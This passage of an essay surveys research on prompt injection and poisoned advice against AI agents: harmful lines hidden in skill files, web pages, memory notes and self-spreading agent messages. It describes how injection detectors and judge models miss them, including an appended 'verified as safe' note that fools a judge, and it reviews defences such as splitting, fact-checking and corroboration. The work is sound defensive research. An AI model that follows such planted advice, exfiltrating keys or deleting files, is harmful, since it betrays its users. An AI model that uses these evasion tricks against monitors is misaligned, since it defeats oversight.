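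The obvious lines are also less obvious than their name suggests, because the name refers to the harm and not the wording. One of them is the seventh item in a list of operating principles in a skill for Python programming. The first six are sound, such as writing tests early. The seventh is presented as a way to protect the user's data, but its steps would lock the user's documents, send the passwords to the attacker and delete the originals. This is very like a post with nine good recommendations and one bad one, except that anyone who reads the steps can see the harm. The comparison is therefore mostly between plain harm and harm that depends on the setting, and agents followed both kinds of instruction about equally often.

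Concealing the harm more thoroughly made a bigger difference. In some trials, Schmotz and colleagues moved the harmful steps into a separate program file and left only an instruction to run it. Success rose to 71.8% for contextual lines and 62.8% for obvious ones, often because the agent ran the program without looking inside. (The paper's text describes an average increase of more than 30 points, but its table shows increases of 18 and 9.)

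### Seeing the danger and acting on it

In the same experiments, models that flagged most attacks as judges still followed many of them as agents. When Schmotz and colleagues had models judge skill files, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended only 5.9% of the skills that contained a contextual line, but as an agent with no policy, it carried out 51.8% of such lines. GPT-5.2-Codex recommended 7.4% of the altered skills and carried out 67.9% of the lines.

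The two sets of trials weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 45 to 60 points. A likely explanation is that asking a model to judge a skill directs its attention to safety, as a warning does for a human expert. An agent making slides isn't prompted to think about safety.

Flagging altered skills is less useful if a judge also rejects many unaltered ones. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex recommended more than 95% of the unaltered skills, so their flagging was fairly selective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended only 1.5% of the altered skills, but it also recommended only 47.1% of the unaltered ones, well below the range of 88% to 99% that the paper gives for its judges overall.

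Researchers therefore can't infer a low attack success rate from a low pass rate, or the other way round. If they ask a model whether a post is safe, agents will probably look more careful than they are in use, while counting only harmful actions will miss the model's ability to recognise the danger when asked.

### The same message as an order or a fact

An order to destroy files and a suggestion about backups differ in more than their wording. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, came closer to changing only the wording. They hid promotional text in the underlying code of web pages that looked neutral to a human reader. They wrote one version as an order to the agent to present a made-up product as an established option, and the other as a false finding in the product's favour, such as the result of a study that never took place. The visible page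 and the hiding places were the same in both.

Thirteen models answered 44 questions each, on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The orders succeeded in about 2 of 572 trials and the false facts in about 14. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for eight of those 14 successes. Without it, the orders would have succeeded in about 1 of 528 trials and the false facts in about 6. Eight of the models never recommended the product with either attack. Both attacks rarely succeeded, and the evidence that false facts generally work better than orders is weak.

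False claims in the visible search results succeeded much more often. Averaged across the models, a single page made to look like the work of an institution succeeded in 14.2% of trials, three pages that seemed to agree independently in 24.8%, and three that cited one another in 37.2%. These attacks changed the number and apparent authority of the sources as well as the wording, so the increase can't be attributed to subtlety alone. A single forum post would have little of that apparent authority or agreement unless its author also wrote the replies.

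A count of successful attacks can miss partial influence. Chen and colleagues had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's goal. They then subtracted the score for the same question with nothing planted. Among the failed attacks that used pages citing one another, 15.0% still raised the score by at least 0.3. In the example of the keys, the agent might not use the shared folder but still list it as a reasonable option for the user.

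### A prompt that helped unevenly

Chen and colleagues also gave three of the models a defensive prompt with instructions to examine their sources, look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and treat web content as possibly hostile. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

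On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt stopped every attack that used hidden text, including the false facts, which had succeeded in 18.2% of trials. But the success rate for the pages that cited one another went from 65.9% to 68.2%, or one extra success in 44 trials. The prompt gave no visible help against that attack on that model, though one extra success is too few to show that it made the model more vulnerable. On MiniMax M2.7, the same prompt reduced that attack's success rate from 45.5% to 25.0%.

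A model that resists false product claims may still show poor judgment about skills. GPT-5.4-mini had an attack success rate of 0.8% in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues then asked it which skill to install for each of ten high-stakes tasks, with three planted pages recommending a skill that didn't exist. It recommended the invented skill and gave an install command all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the skill all ten times, but it also rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight of ten trials with nothing planted. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate.

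### An attacker who keeps rewriting

Most of these experiments used fixed attacks. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, let the attacker revise its attack after each failure. They saved the web pages a model had found for a question, such as which hotels to choose, and had a language model edit one page to favour a chosen business. Another model checked where the business appeared in the resulting recommendation and gave the editor feedback. The editor had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 techniques, and a trial ended in success if the business reached first place.

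Each attempt started from the original page. The editor could insert text or change the details of links and images, but it could not delete existing text. The setting is therefore closer to Trojan knowledge than a page written entirely by the attacker would be, although the editor added promotional claims rather than changing advice.

The editor reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Caville and colleagues retried the successful edits in new sessions, where the edits worked 80.5% of the time on average. Statements about a business's ranking and ready-made lists were generally more effective than orders, although how much more depended on the model.

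A success rate of 50% after up to 20 attempts isn't comparable with a rate for single attempts. The 124 trials covered only eight question-model pairs, and both models were versions of Claude, so the result may not hold elsewhere. However, it is consistent with the small difference between hidden facts and hidden orders, and the sources accompanying each page stayed the same throughout. Together, the two studies make it reasonable to expect that a false statement will usually influence a search agent at least as well as a command, but neither supports a specific estimate of how much better.

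### Advice on the subject the user asked about

Besides its wording, the tenth recommendation has the advantage of concerning exactly what the user wants done. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that kind of relevance matters for false notes in an agent's memory. A note might claim that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. In later conversations, half of the requests were on the same topic as the note and half were unrelated.

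In the tests where the agent could take actions, a separate model chose which notes to retrieve. It chose the false note for 94% to 98% of related requests, depending on the agent's model, and for 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once the note was in its context, the agent acted on it in 60% to 89% of related conversations and in 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

An attack has to succeed at both stages, so the two rates multiply. For GPT-5.5, the rates for related requests were 96% and 79%, or about 76% combined. For unrelated requests, both were 13%, or under 2% combined. A note about where to back up keys would therefore be most likely to cause harm when the user next has a key to store.

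This comparison concerns the notes' topic, not whether their wording is overt or subtle. To get the notes stored, Pulipaka and colleagues planted instructions that a search program had refined over repeated attempts. They also tried an existing attack that placed the false note inside a made-up user review. When GPT-5.5 controlled its own memory, it stored 99.8% of notes about its behaviour with the refined instructions and 4.2% with the review. DeepSeek V4 Pro stored 96.2% and 79.0%, respectively.

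Commands did better than content that blends in in these figures, but the difference partly reflects effort. The program had improved the instructions specifically to get notes stored, while the review was adapted from someone else's attack. The goal was also unusual. An attacker who wants a false fact about the user written to memory may need to ask for it, but one who wants bad security advice followed can let the agent decide that the advice is worth keeping.

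### Harm presented as good practice

Liu and colleagues studied guidance much closer in tone to the tenth recommendation and measured both whether agents followed it and whether scanners flagged it. They tested 26 harmful skills on six models, with two deliberately vague user requests for each skill. Two of the skills, which described collecting passwords and keys as part of a backup or a move to a new computer, succeeded across a broad range of models.

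The scanners missed almost all of the 26 harmful skills. A search for suspicious patterns flagged one, an open-source scanner called LLM Guard flagged none, and a two-stage classifier that used Claude for its final decision flagged one. A commercial service that scores skills from 0 (harmless) to 100 (highly malicious) gave the ten most dangerous ones an average of 19.75, but gave 100 to an official OpenClaw skill that openly modifies the system. So a score based on visible capabilities can rate a legitimate skill as much more dangerous than a harmful one described as routine maintenance.

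These results don't show how much harder subtle guidance is to catch, because Liu and colleagues didn't test an overt version of the same skills. The success rates may also include some harm that would have occurred without the planted guidance. When the team ran the requests without it on DeepSeek-V3, some answers still counted as successes in three of the six categories of harm. They ran this check on only one model, so it is unclear how much to subtract for the others.

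### A matched test of the post about keys

None of these experiments compares an overt attack with a sound security post in which one recommendation has been changed to do the same damage. The reviews and search results influence a choice between products, where the agent has no sound advice from the same author to weigh. The skill files do mix good and bad instructions, but users install skills for agents to follow, so agents are probably more likely to obey them than a stranger's post. The figures could therefore be too high or too low for the case of the keys, and averaging them wouldn't fix this.

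A direct test would start with a set of posts that several security professionals had checked and found sound. Researchers would then prepare four versions of each:

| Version | Other nine recommendations | Tenth recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Included | Keep the backup where only the owner can open it |
| **Altered** | Included | Keep the backup in a folder that other people can open |
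| **Overt** | Included | Ignore the user's wishes and copy the keys to that same folder for the writer |
| **Alone** | Left out | The same line as in the altered version |

The altered and overt versions would put the keys in the same place, so any difference in results would come from how the post got the agent to do it. Comparing the altered version with the line alone would show whether the nine good recommendations make the bad one more persuasive. The tenth line should keep the same position and roughly the same length throughout.

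Each agent would get dummy keys, a working set of folders, and a request to sort out how its user stores keys. In half of the trials, the folder in the altered version would be open to other people. In the rest, its settings would make it private, so the same advice would be harmless. An agent that checks the settings would use the folder only when it was private, while one that reacts only to the wording would either trust the advice in both cases or refuse it in both.

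For every post, researchers could record whether an injection detector flagged it, whether the model called it unsafe when asked to review it, and whether a dummy key ended up in the open folder while the model was working. They could check the last outcome by looking in the folder, without using a language model as a judge. Recording all three outcomes for each post would also show how often a model calls a post unsafe in review but still puts the key in the open folder when working. Researchers could measure false alarm rates on the sound versions of the posts.

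Smaller differences take more trials to detect. Separating success rates of 40% and 60% would take about 95 independent trials of each version, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Separating 60% from 66%, roughly the unfiltered gap between false hazards and planted commands, would take about 1,000 of each. Repeated runs of one post are not independent, because they share the same wording and mistake. Ten new posts would provide much more evidence than ten more runs of an old one, so most of the work would go into writing posts and having professionals check them.

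## First view: read the text better

The simplest defence against Trojan knowledge is to read the post about keys more carefully before the agent acts on it. There is a good case for having a detector or a second language model do this. The check takes few resources, and a forum can run it once, when the post appears. It happens before the agent has copied a key anywhere, so no harm has been done yet. It also needs no outside source, so it works on subjects that have no trustworthy reference.

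A model that knows the subject should see that the tenth recommendation is wrong. Language models have learned from many security guides, few of which would recommend a backup that other people can open. In the skill-file tests by Schmotz and colleagues, the best judges rejected nearly all of the skills with a contextual line and few of the unaltered ones. In general, how well reading works depends heavily on the question the detector or model has to answer.

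### Detectors trained on planted commands

Most ready-made filters are injection detectors. Developers train them on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The surrounding software then blocks any text that the detector scores as too likely to be an attack.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested how well this training carries over to other attacks, using three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt-Guard family. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the attacks. Some were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its safety rules. Others were "hijacks", instructions at the end of an email or table that told the model to do something like answer in emojis or in another language. Biswas also used a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B,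 as a fourth detector by asking it whether each text contained an injection.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Hijacks missed | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ProtectAI** | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| **Prompt-Guard-2, larger version** | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| **Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version** | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B as judge** | 8.1% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

All four caught most jailbreaks and missed most hijacks. The three released detectors were built to catch attacks much like the jailbreaks. ProtectAI's detector scored hijacked documents above clean ones less often than chance would.

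"Confidently wrong" in the title refers to the scores of the missed attacks, which averaged about 0.01 or less. The thresholds partly explain these low scores. ProtectAI's threshold was 0.028, so any attack it missed had to score below that. The average score across all hijacks, caught or missed, doesn't depend on the threshold, and it was about 0.15 for ProtectAI and below 0.01 for both versions of Prompt-Guard. A low score from one of these detectors is therefore poor evidence that a text is safe. Sending borderline cases to a human wouldn't help much, because few of the missed hijacks would look borderline.

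Another of Biswas's experiments is closer to the post about keys. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 alone and 0.070 inside ordinary documents. To check whether length was responsible, Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. The score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. So sound text can hide a planted line from at least one detector, and dilution from averaging over a longer post doesn't fully explain why. The Prompt-Guard detectors gave the same instructions very low scores whatever surrounded them.

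Newer detectors may cope better with hijacks. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions with a probability, on two collections of injections, one from the benchmark that supplied Biswas's hijacks. Jev would score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text at least 95% of the time.

But they asked Jev whether the text contains instructions meant to override or redirect the original task. By their criteria, ordinary content without such instructions is harmless. The tenth recommendation is about how to store keys, which is what the user asked about, so the correct answer is no. Even a perfectly accurate detector of this kind would let the post through, because it checks for attempts to change the task, not for harmful advice.

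Honest security advice tends to set off false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector could score above 0.98 on F1, where 1 is perfect, and still flag about a third of harmless security-related texts from public collections. They chose those texts to provoke false alarms, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday use, but a forum thread about looking after keys would be fairly similar to them.

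Shire and Kim also trained three detectors, but none could keep F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or fewer of the public texts, at any threshold. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on other look-alikes written for the purpose, but most false alarms on the public texts remained. An injection detector could therefore flag an honest guide to keys and let the altered one through.

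### One verdict or ten

A general language model can answer any question put into words, so a developer can ask it about harm instead of redirection. The easy way is to show the model the whole post and ask whether it is safe to follow. The model then gives a single verdict on all ten recommendations, nine of which are sound advice on looking after keys. The developer can instead split the post and ask, for each recommendation, what would happen if the agent followed it.

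For the post about keys, the model acting as judge would first list every action that the post might lead a reader to take. The list should include actions that the author only implies. If he writes that many teams keep a backup in the shared folder, the judge should list "keep a backup in the shared folder". For each action, the judge then works out what would change and, in particular, who could use a key afterwards. Finally, it compares the result with what the user wants, which is for nobody but her and her agent to be able to use her keys. Four of the ten would come out like this:

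| Recommendation | What would follow | Who could use a key | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep keys out of program code** | Someone who copies the code gets no key | The user and her agent | Sound |
| **Give each key the narrowest permissions** | A stolen key gives access to less | The user and her agent | Sound |
| **Replace keys on a schedule** | Old copies stop working, and the agent needs the new key | The user and her agent | Sound, with some extra work |
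| **Keep a backup in the shared folder** | The folder holds a copy of every key, including each new one | Anyone who can open the folder | Harmful unless only the user and her agent can open it |

The tenth recommendation stands out in the third column, although its wording is as ordinary as the rest. The judge never averages the verdicts, so the nine good recommendations don't obscure the tenth. The developer can also remove just that line and leave the agent the other nine.

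Some lines of advice are harmful only in combination, as when one puts the backup of the keys in a team folder and a later one gives visitors access to that folder. Checking every pair in a list of ten would take 45 comparisons, so it is easier to finish by asking who could read the keys if the agent followed the whole post.

Splitting makes judging more expensive because the judge answers about ten questions instead of one. This may matter less as cheap judges appear. Jev can answer independent questions in parallel, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which it came close to GPT-6's accuracy on preference and factuality tasks at 0.36% of the cost. False alarms are a bigger worry because they add up over ten questions, just as they do when a detector scores each sentence separately.

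The review also needs to be a separate step, because models that reject a harmful line when asked to judge it often carry it out when working as agents. A developer who relies on the agent to notice bad lines while it works may therefore get little benefit from the model's ability to recognize them.

A judge is vulnerable because it may obey the text it is judging. When Biswas appended a note to each attack telling the judge that the content was verified as safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same note made the attacks much easier for ordinary detectors to spot, and ProtectAI's miss rate fell from 68% to 19%. It would therefore be reasonable to run an ordinary injection detector alongside the judge, even though the detector doesn't help against the tenth recommendation itself.

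### One wrong sentence in a clinical note

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a large test of this kind of reading. It contains 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or has exactly one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Most are based on medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the text. The others are real hospital notes, and medical students changed one item in half of them.

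One very short example describes a person with an overactive enzyme and gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria, when it should be gout. The wording contains no sign of the error, so only a reader who knows what the enzyme does can catch it.

The standard prompt tells the model that the text may contain one error and that it should check every sentence. This resembles splitting a post into recommendations, although the prompt doesn't ask what would follow from each sentence. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, later ran newer models on the same test. The table shows how often each reader was right about whether a note contained an error:

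| Reader | Exam-based notes | Hospital notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| **o1-preview** | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |
| **GPT-5, standard prompt** | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| **GPT-5, optimised prompt** | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| **First doctor** | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| **Second doctor** | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

About half of the test notes contained an error, so a reader who always reported one would score 51%. The doctors read 569 of the 925 notes, which makes the comparison with the models approximate.

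Models with similar scores can behave very differently. The figures Ben Abacha and colleagues give for each error type imply that o1-preview caught about 95% of the errors but also reported errors in about 62% of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 63% of the errors and raised false alarms on about 22% of the correct notes. At either rate, false alarms would far outnumber real catches on a forum where bad posts are rare. An agent that merely rechecks flagged advice might tolerate a false-alarm rate of 22%, but not 62%.

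### Critics that learn from planted errors

The same trade-off had appeared in CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To give the researchers known errors to train with, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. When the researchers adjusted it to criticise more thoroughly, it found more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

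The method would suit Trojan knowledge, because anyone with a sound post can make a training example by changing one line. Myles and colleagues did something similar with clinical notes, but they changed the prompt rather than the model. An automated procedure showed a second model the first model's mistakes, along with the wrong sentence and its correction, and the second model rewrote the prompt. After many rounds, GPT-5's score rose from 66.9% to 78.5%, between those of the two doctors.

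Choosing a newer model made less difference. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.8%, Grok 4 67.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.7%, all below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 2024. These were leading models in 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

A critic trained on planted errors might learn the habits of the people who planted them instead of how to recognise harm. Shire and Kim saw something like this, as their extra training examples helped mainly with similar examples. The clinical results are more encouraging, because the new instructions came entirely from exam-based notes yet raised GPT-5's score on hospital notes by about 15 points. GPT-5 presumably already had much of the medical knowledge and needed direction in using it, while a small detector has to learn nearly everything from its examples. If so, a large model with well-chosen instructions is more likely to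 catch the tenth recommendation than a small classifier with more data.

Having models check one another can also reduce invented errors. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a system in which several models share the work of finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. For the post about keys, a second model could try to explain exactly how each flagged line would let a stranger get a key, and the system could drop any flag the second model couldn't explain.

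### Warning the agent

A developer could also skip the separate review and tell the agent to be wary. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested such a warning against messages that spread from agent to agent. In one set of experiments, agents met in pairs. One carried a message in a file that its software loaded at the start of every session. The message instructed it to persuade the other agent to copy the text and carry out some action, from creating a file containing an advertisement to deleting files from the user's home directory. The first carrier in a chain succeeded in 61% of its attempts.

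Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the other agent's file, warning of self-spreading patterns of thought. This almost completely stopped the spread, and it didn't recover when they used an automated search to develop new messages that might overcome the warning. Some of the warned agents also persuaded the carrier to delete its message.

Part of this applies to Trojan knowledge. The message about deleting files described the deletion as tidying up after a previous user of a shared machine. Much like the tenth recommendation, it presented something harmful as good practice, and agents without the warning often accepted it.

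However, the warning could describe a visible feature of these messages, because each one included a request to copy it and pass it on, which is rare in honest advice. The post about keys contains no such request, so an agent could follow the same warning and still write the backup. A warning about Trojan knowledge would have to be something like "one line of otherwise good advice may be harmful", which doesn't describe any visible feature. It might still help by prompting the agent to question each line as a forewarned expert would. The defensive prompt in the search experiments by Chen and colleagues was similarly general, and its benefit varied a lot between models and attacks.

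The messages also spread much less when Papadopoulos and colleagues made a smaller change, telling agents that the conversation was taking place on a social network. A developer could label forum posts as the work of strangers with little effort, though this would presumably make the agent more doubtful of the nine good recommendations too.

### Looking inside the model

A model that recognises a harmful line when judging a text, but follows it when acting as an agent, may hold information that never affects its actions. Researchers can look for this information directly with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers computed inside the model as it processes a text.

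Apollo Research tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probes caught 95% to 99% of the model's deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered them too unreliable for a robust defence. The probes were also meant to detect dishonesty by the model. If an agent recommends the shared folder because it believes the post, it isn't being dishonest, and a probe of this type would probably find nothing.

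*AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector for text that a model reads. It uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text affects the processing of the rest, to separate instructions that conflict with the intended task from instructions that fit it. The detector worked well with three models on attacks outside its training data. It can therefore avoid flagging every imperative in a guide, but the tenth recommendation fits the intended task, so the distinction helps the attacker.

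A probe for bad advice would need different training examples, and it would learn whatever separates the harmless ones from the harmful ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the internal pattern linked to the mystical and science-fiction language common in their self-spreading messages, by comparing messages that had the language with plainer versions. Strengthening that pattern inside two models made them contact other agents more often, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the plainer versions also urged the reader less strongly to spread the message. Pairs of posts that differ only in the tenth line would reduce that risk. Even then, the probe could detect the harm only if the model's internal numbers already reflected it, and most users of commercial models can't see those numbers.

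### What the text cannot settle

All these methods depend on what the post contains and what the model already knows, and for some claims that isn't enough. A post may recommend a backup service that opened last week, or report that a provider changed its default settings yesterday. Wang and colleagues asked Jev about popular news events and found that it recognised those from 2024 but not those they chose from 2025 and 2026. Other facts are local, such as who can open a particular folder, and more training won't supply them.

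Models may struggle with unfamiliar material even when it isn't new. In the clinical tests, o1-preview and GPT-5 with the standard prompt both scored about 15 points lower on the private hospital notes than on the exam-based ones. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that o1-preview did better on the exam-based notes because they came from public texts. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the hospital notes, so familiarity can't fully explain the results.

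Errors may also be easier to catch in the hospital notes than in advice, because each planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, which gave a careful reader something to compare it with. A harmful sentence about where to keep a backup need not contradict anything else in the post.

Supporters of reading can reply that the attacker has less freedom than this suggests. He usually wants access, money or data, and most ways of getting them break old, widely known rules. For example, people shouldn't leave a secret where others can read it or run a stranger's program without looking inside. A model can apply the first rule to an unfamiliar backup service by checking who else can read what is stored there. In one exchange that Papadopoulos and colleagues recorded, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to run an install script, giving the general reasons that the script came from an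 unknown source and that the message behaved like a computer worm. Neither reason required knowing what the script did.

This reply is convincing when the post's wording is enough to show that a rule has been broken, as it is if the tenth recommendation names a public folder. It is unclear how many harmful changes are like that, and an attacker who expects a careful reader can choose a vaguer name, such as "the sync folder". The judge can still answer "safe only if nobody else can open this folder", which is more useful than a pass or a flag because the agent then knows which setting to check before copying any keys.

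## Second view: check the claim and its source against outside evidence

On the second view, the agent should check advice against outside evidence before acting on it. For example, a judge that reads the post about keys might answer "safe only if nobody else can open this folder." The post can't show whether that condition is met, so the agent should check the folder's sharing settings. For other advice, the evidence might be in a provider's documentation or in what other experts recommend.

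Schlichtkrull makes the fullest case for checking outside evidence. He writes that "persuadability is a feature, not a bug". A user sends an agent to look for advice because she wants it to learn something, and an agent that no stranger could persuade would be safe from the one harmful recommendation in ten but would learn nothing from the nine sound ones. The agent therefore has to work out which claims not to believe, and he argues that the text alone is a poor guide. He cites research in which even human experts did no better than chance at judging intent from wording. Careful readers look for other sources and find out who the writer is. Researchers in automated fact-checking have been trying to get software to do the same since at least 2014, and he proposes that agents use their methods.

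### Five steps, applied to the post about keys

Schlichtkrull's procedure has five steps: choose which claims to check, find evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe, and explain the decision.

Every check takes time and money, so the agent has to choose which claims to check. Human fact-checkers often start with the claims that would do the most harm. If "Replace keys on a schedule" turns out to be bad advice, the user does a little extra work, but a backup in the wrong place could give away every key she has. The agent should therefore check the tenth recommendation, which covers the backup, first. To make that choice, it still has to notice the danger when it reads the advice. If it takes the backup for routine housekeeping, it will check other claims instead and never apply the later steps to the backup. A developer could reduce that risk with a fixed rule, such as checking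 any advice about where a key should go.

Next, the agent looks for evidence. It could check the documentation of the service that issued the key, other guides, and the folder's sharing settings. Schlichtkrull deals mainly with evidence from the web, but the settings are probably the best evidence here, since they show directly who can access the folder and a forum poster can't alter them. He also recommends databases of past fact-checks, because misleading claims tend to recur. A shared list of bad security advice could serve the same purpose, though it wouldn't help the first agent to encounter a new piece of it.

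The agent then considers who is making each claim. The post's author may have joined the forum last week or answered questions about keys for five years. The agent should look just as closely at who wrote the guides it found, because a guide that contradicts the post could be the one written to mislead.

The decision is easy if the agent finds that the folder is open to the public. It is harder if the agent finds nothing, or finds two guides that disagree, and Schlichtkrull says agents need a defined behaviour for both situations. For the keys, a sensible rule would be to make no backup yet and tell the user, because a missing backup does no harm until someone loses a key.

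Finally, the agent might explain that it followed nine recommendations and left out the tenth because eleven other people can open the folder. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which explanations made people less likely to over-rely on an AI system, as long as the explanations were easy to understand. An explanation also lets the user correct the agent, for example if those eleven people are colleagues who are supposed to have the keys.

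### Sixty cases and nineteen models

Schlichtkrull tested part of this procedure. He had Claude Opus 4 draft 60 scenarios, ten in each of six areas (finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products), and then edited them by hand. In each one, a model is researching something for a user and comes across a deceptive text, such as an advertisement for an investment scheme with steady monthly returns of 8–12%. The model has to say whether it should pass the information on.

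Without protection, the 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the attacks. Fake charities got through almost every time, while financial and health scams did so a little under three-quarters of the time. He then added a sentence refuting the text, a critical note about its source, or both. The averages below give each model equal weight:

| Added to the prompt | Lowest share passed on | Average | Highest share passed on |
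|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61.7% | 88% | 98.3% |
| **Fact-check** | 3.3% | 39% | 76.7% |
| **Source warning** | 0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| **Both** | 0% | 5% | 31.7% |

Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and source warnings, and the prompt presented them as if the model had also found them. Each refutation addressed the right claim and reached the right conclusion, so the experiment tests how models decide after a perfect search for evidence. Most models changed their answers, but some often didn't. Cohere's Command R+ still passed along 31.7% of the attacks when given both a refutation and a source warning.

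Finding the evidence may be the harder part. Schlichtkrull reports that the best current fact-checking systems correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose an agent finds what it needs 62.5% of the time and then does as well as the average model with both kinds of evidence. The rest of the time, it does as badly as the average model with neither. It would pass on

0.625 × 5% + 0.375 × 88% = 36%

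of the attacks. This is only a rough illustration. A failed search can return misleading evidence as well as none, and claims in the news may be harder or easier to check than advice about keys. But it suggests that the 5% in the table is a long way from what an agent would achieve on its own.

He reports no test with honest documents either. A model that rejected everything whenever it saw a warning would score perfectly, and eight of the 19 passed nothing on when they had both kinds of evidence. Some of them may have weighed the evidence well, while others may only have reacted to the warning. To tell these apart, a researcher could include sound posts with accurate, favourable notes about their authors and see how many the models kept.

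Telling a model to be careful helped less than giving it evidence. Grok 3 relayed 91.7% of the attacks with a generic prompt and 65.0% with the official prompt from its developer, xAI. The official prompt includes advice not to trust sources blindly, but when Schlichtkrull removed that advice, the figure rose only to 70.0%, a difference of three cases out of 60. The advice helped somewhat more when the model also had a fact-check to use.

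### An instruction to seek corroboration

Corroboration is support for a claim from sources that did not copy it from one another. Zendel and colleagues used their pages of planted reviews to test a system prompt requiring it. They instructed the agent to treat a safety claim about a business as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts were very similar in wording, timing or storyline. The agent could still mention an unverified claim, but it needed independent support before ruling a business out.

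Across 450 answers from three models, the success rate of the false hazards fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. Agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers but mostly stopped acting on it, ruling out a genuine business in only 4.0%, compared with 90.9% without the instruction. Nobody gave the agents a refutation, so in that respect this is stronger evidence than Schlichtkrull's experiment.

The instruction describes this particular attack quite closely, though, and the attacker did not try to fake corroboration. A more broadly worded instruction may help less. The defensive prompt that Chen and colleagues tested also asked for independent sources, and it helped unevenly.

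The rule also delays true warnings that come from a single source. If one customer finds that a jeep's brakes don't work, her review has no more support than a false one would, and the agent may note it and book the jeep anyway. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it for others to measure. It also arises in security, where the first person to report that a service is leaking keys has no one else to confirm it.

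How long an agent should wait for a second source depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose the agent reads a warning in a single post that it should replace a key. Replacing the key wastes a few minutes if the warning is false and may save the account if it is true, so the agent hardly needs a second source. The agent should be much more suspicious of a single post with instructions to copy a key somewhere new, because anyone who reads the copy can use the key until the owner replaces it.

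The instruction would also need different wording to help with the tenth recommendation. The current wording covers warnings about a business, and an agent that sets aside an unverified warning makes the choice it would have made anyway. The tenth recommendation proposes an action, so the instruction would have to tell the agent not to take that action until the advice is verified.

### How much independence is worth

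The instruction asks for independent support because several sources that copied one another are worth little more than one. Suppose five guides say where to keep a backup, and each has a 10% chance of giving the same wrong answer. An agent that follows the majority goes wrong only if at least three guides are wrong. If the guides are independent, the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

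or about 0.9%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five guides are wrong. If all five copied the same source, they are right or wrong together, and the chance is 10%, which is no better than reading one guide.

It doesn't take much copying to lose the benefit:

| Where the five guides come from | Chance that at least three are wrong |
|---|---|
| **Five separate sources** | 0.9% |
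| **Two share a source, three are separate** | 2.8% |
| **Three share a source, two are separate** | 10% |
| **All five share a source** | 10% |

If three of the five guides share a source, that source decides the majority. The 10% is an invented figure for honest error, but an attacker who writes three of the guides doesn't have to rely on chance.

Sources can also share a mistake without copying. The three professionals in the study by Redmiles and colleagues who disagreed with the current standard on changing passwords may well have learned the older rule in similar places. An agent that asks three language models for a second opinion could get the same mistake from all three, since they have probably learned from many of the same web pages.

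An agent can look for signs of copying, such as shared phrases, shared errors, and links that lead back to a single page. Finding none is only weak evidence that the sources are independent, because anyone with a language model can reword a page in seconds.

### Answering from each source separately

An agent that reads all its sources together may follow a bad one even when most of them are sound. Researchers have studied this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using texts returned by a search.

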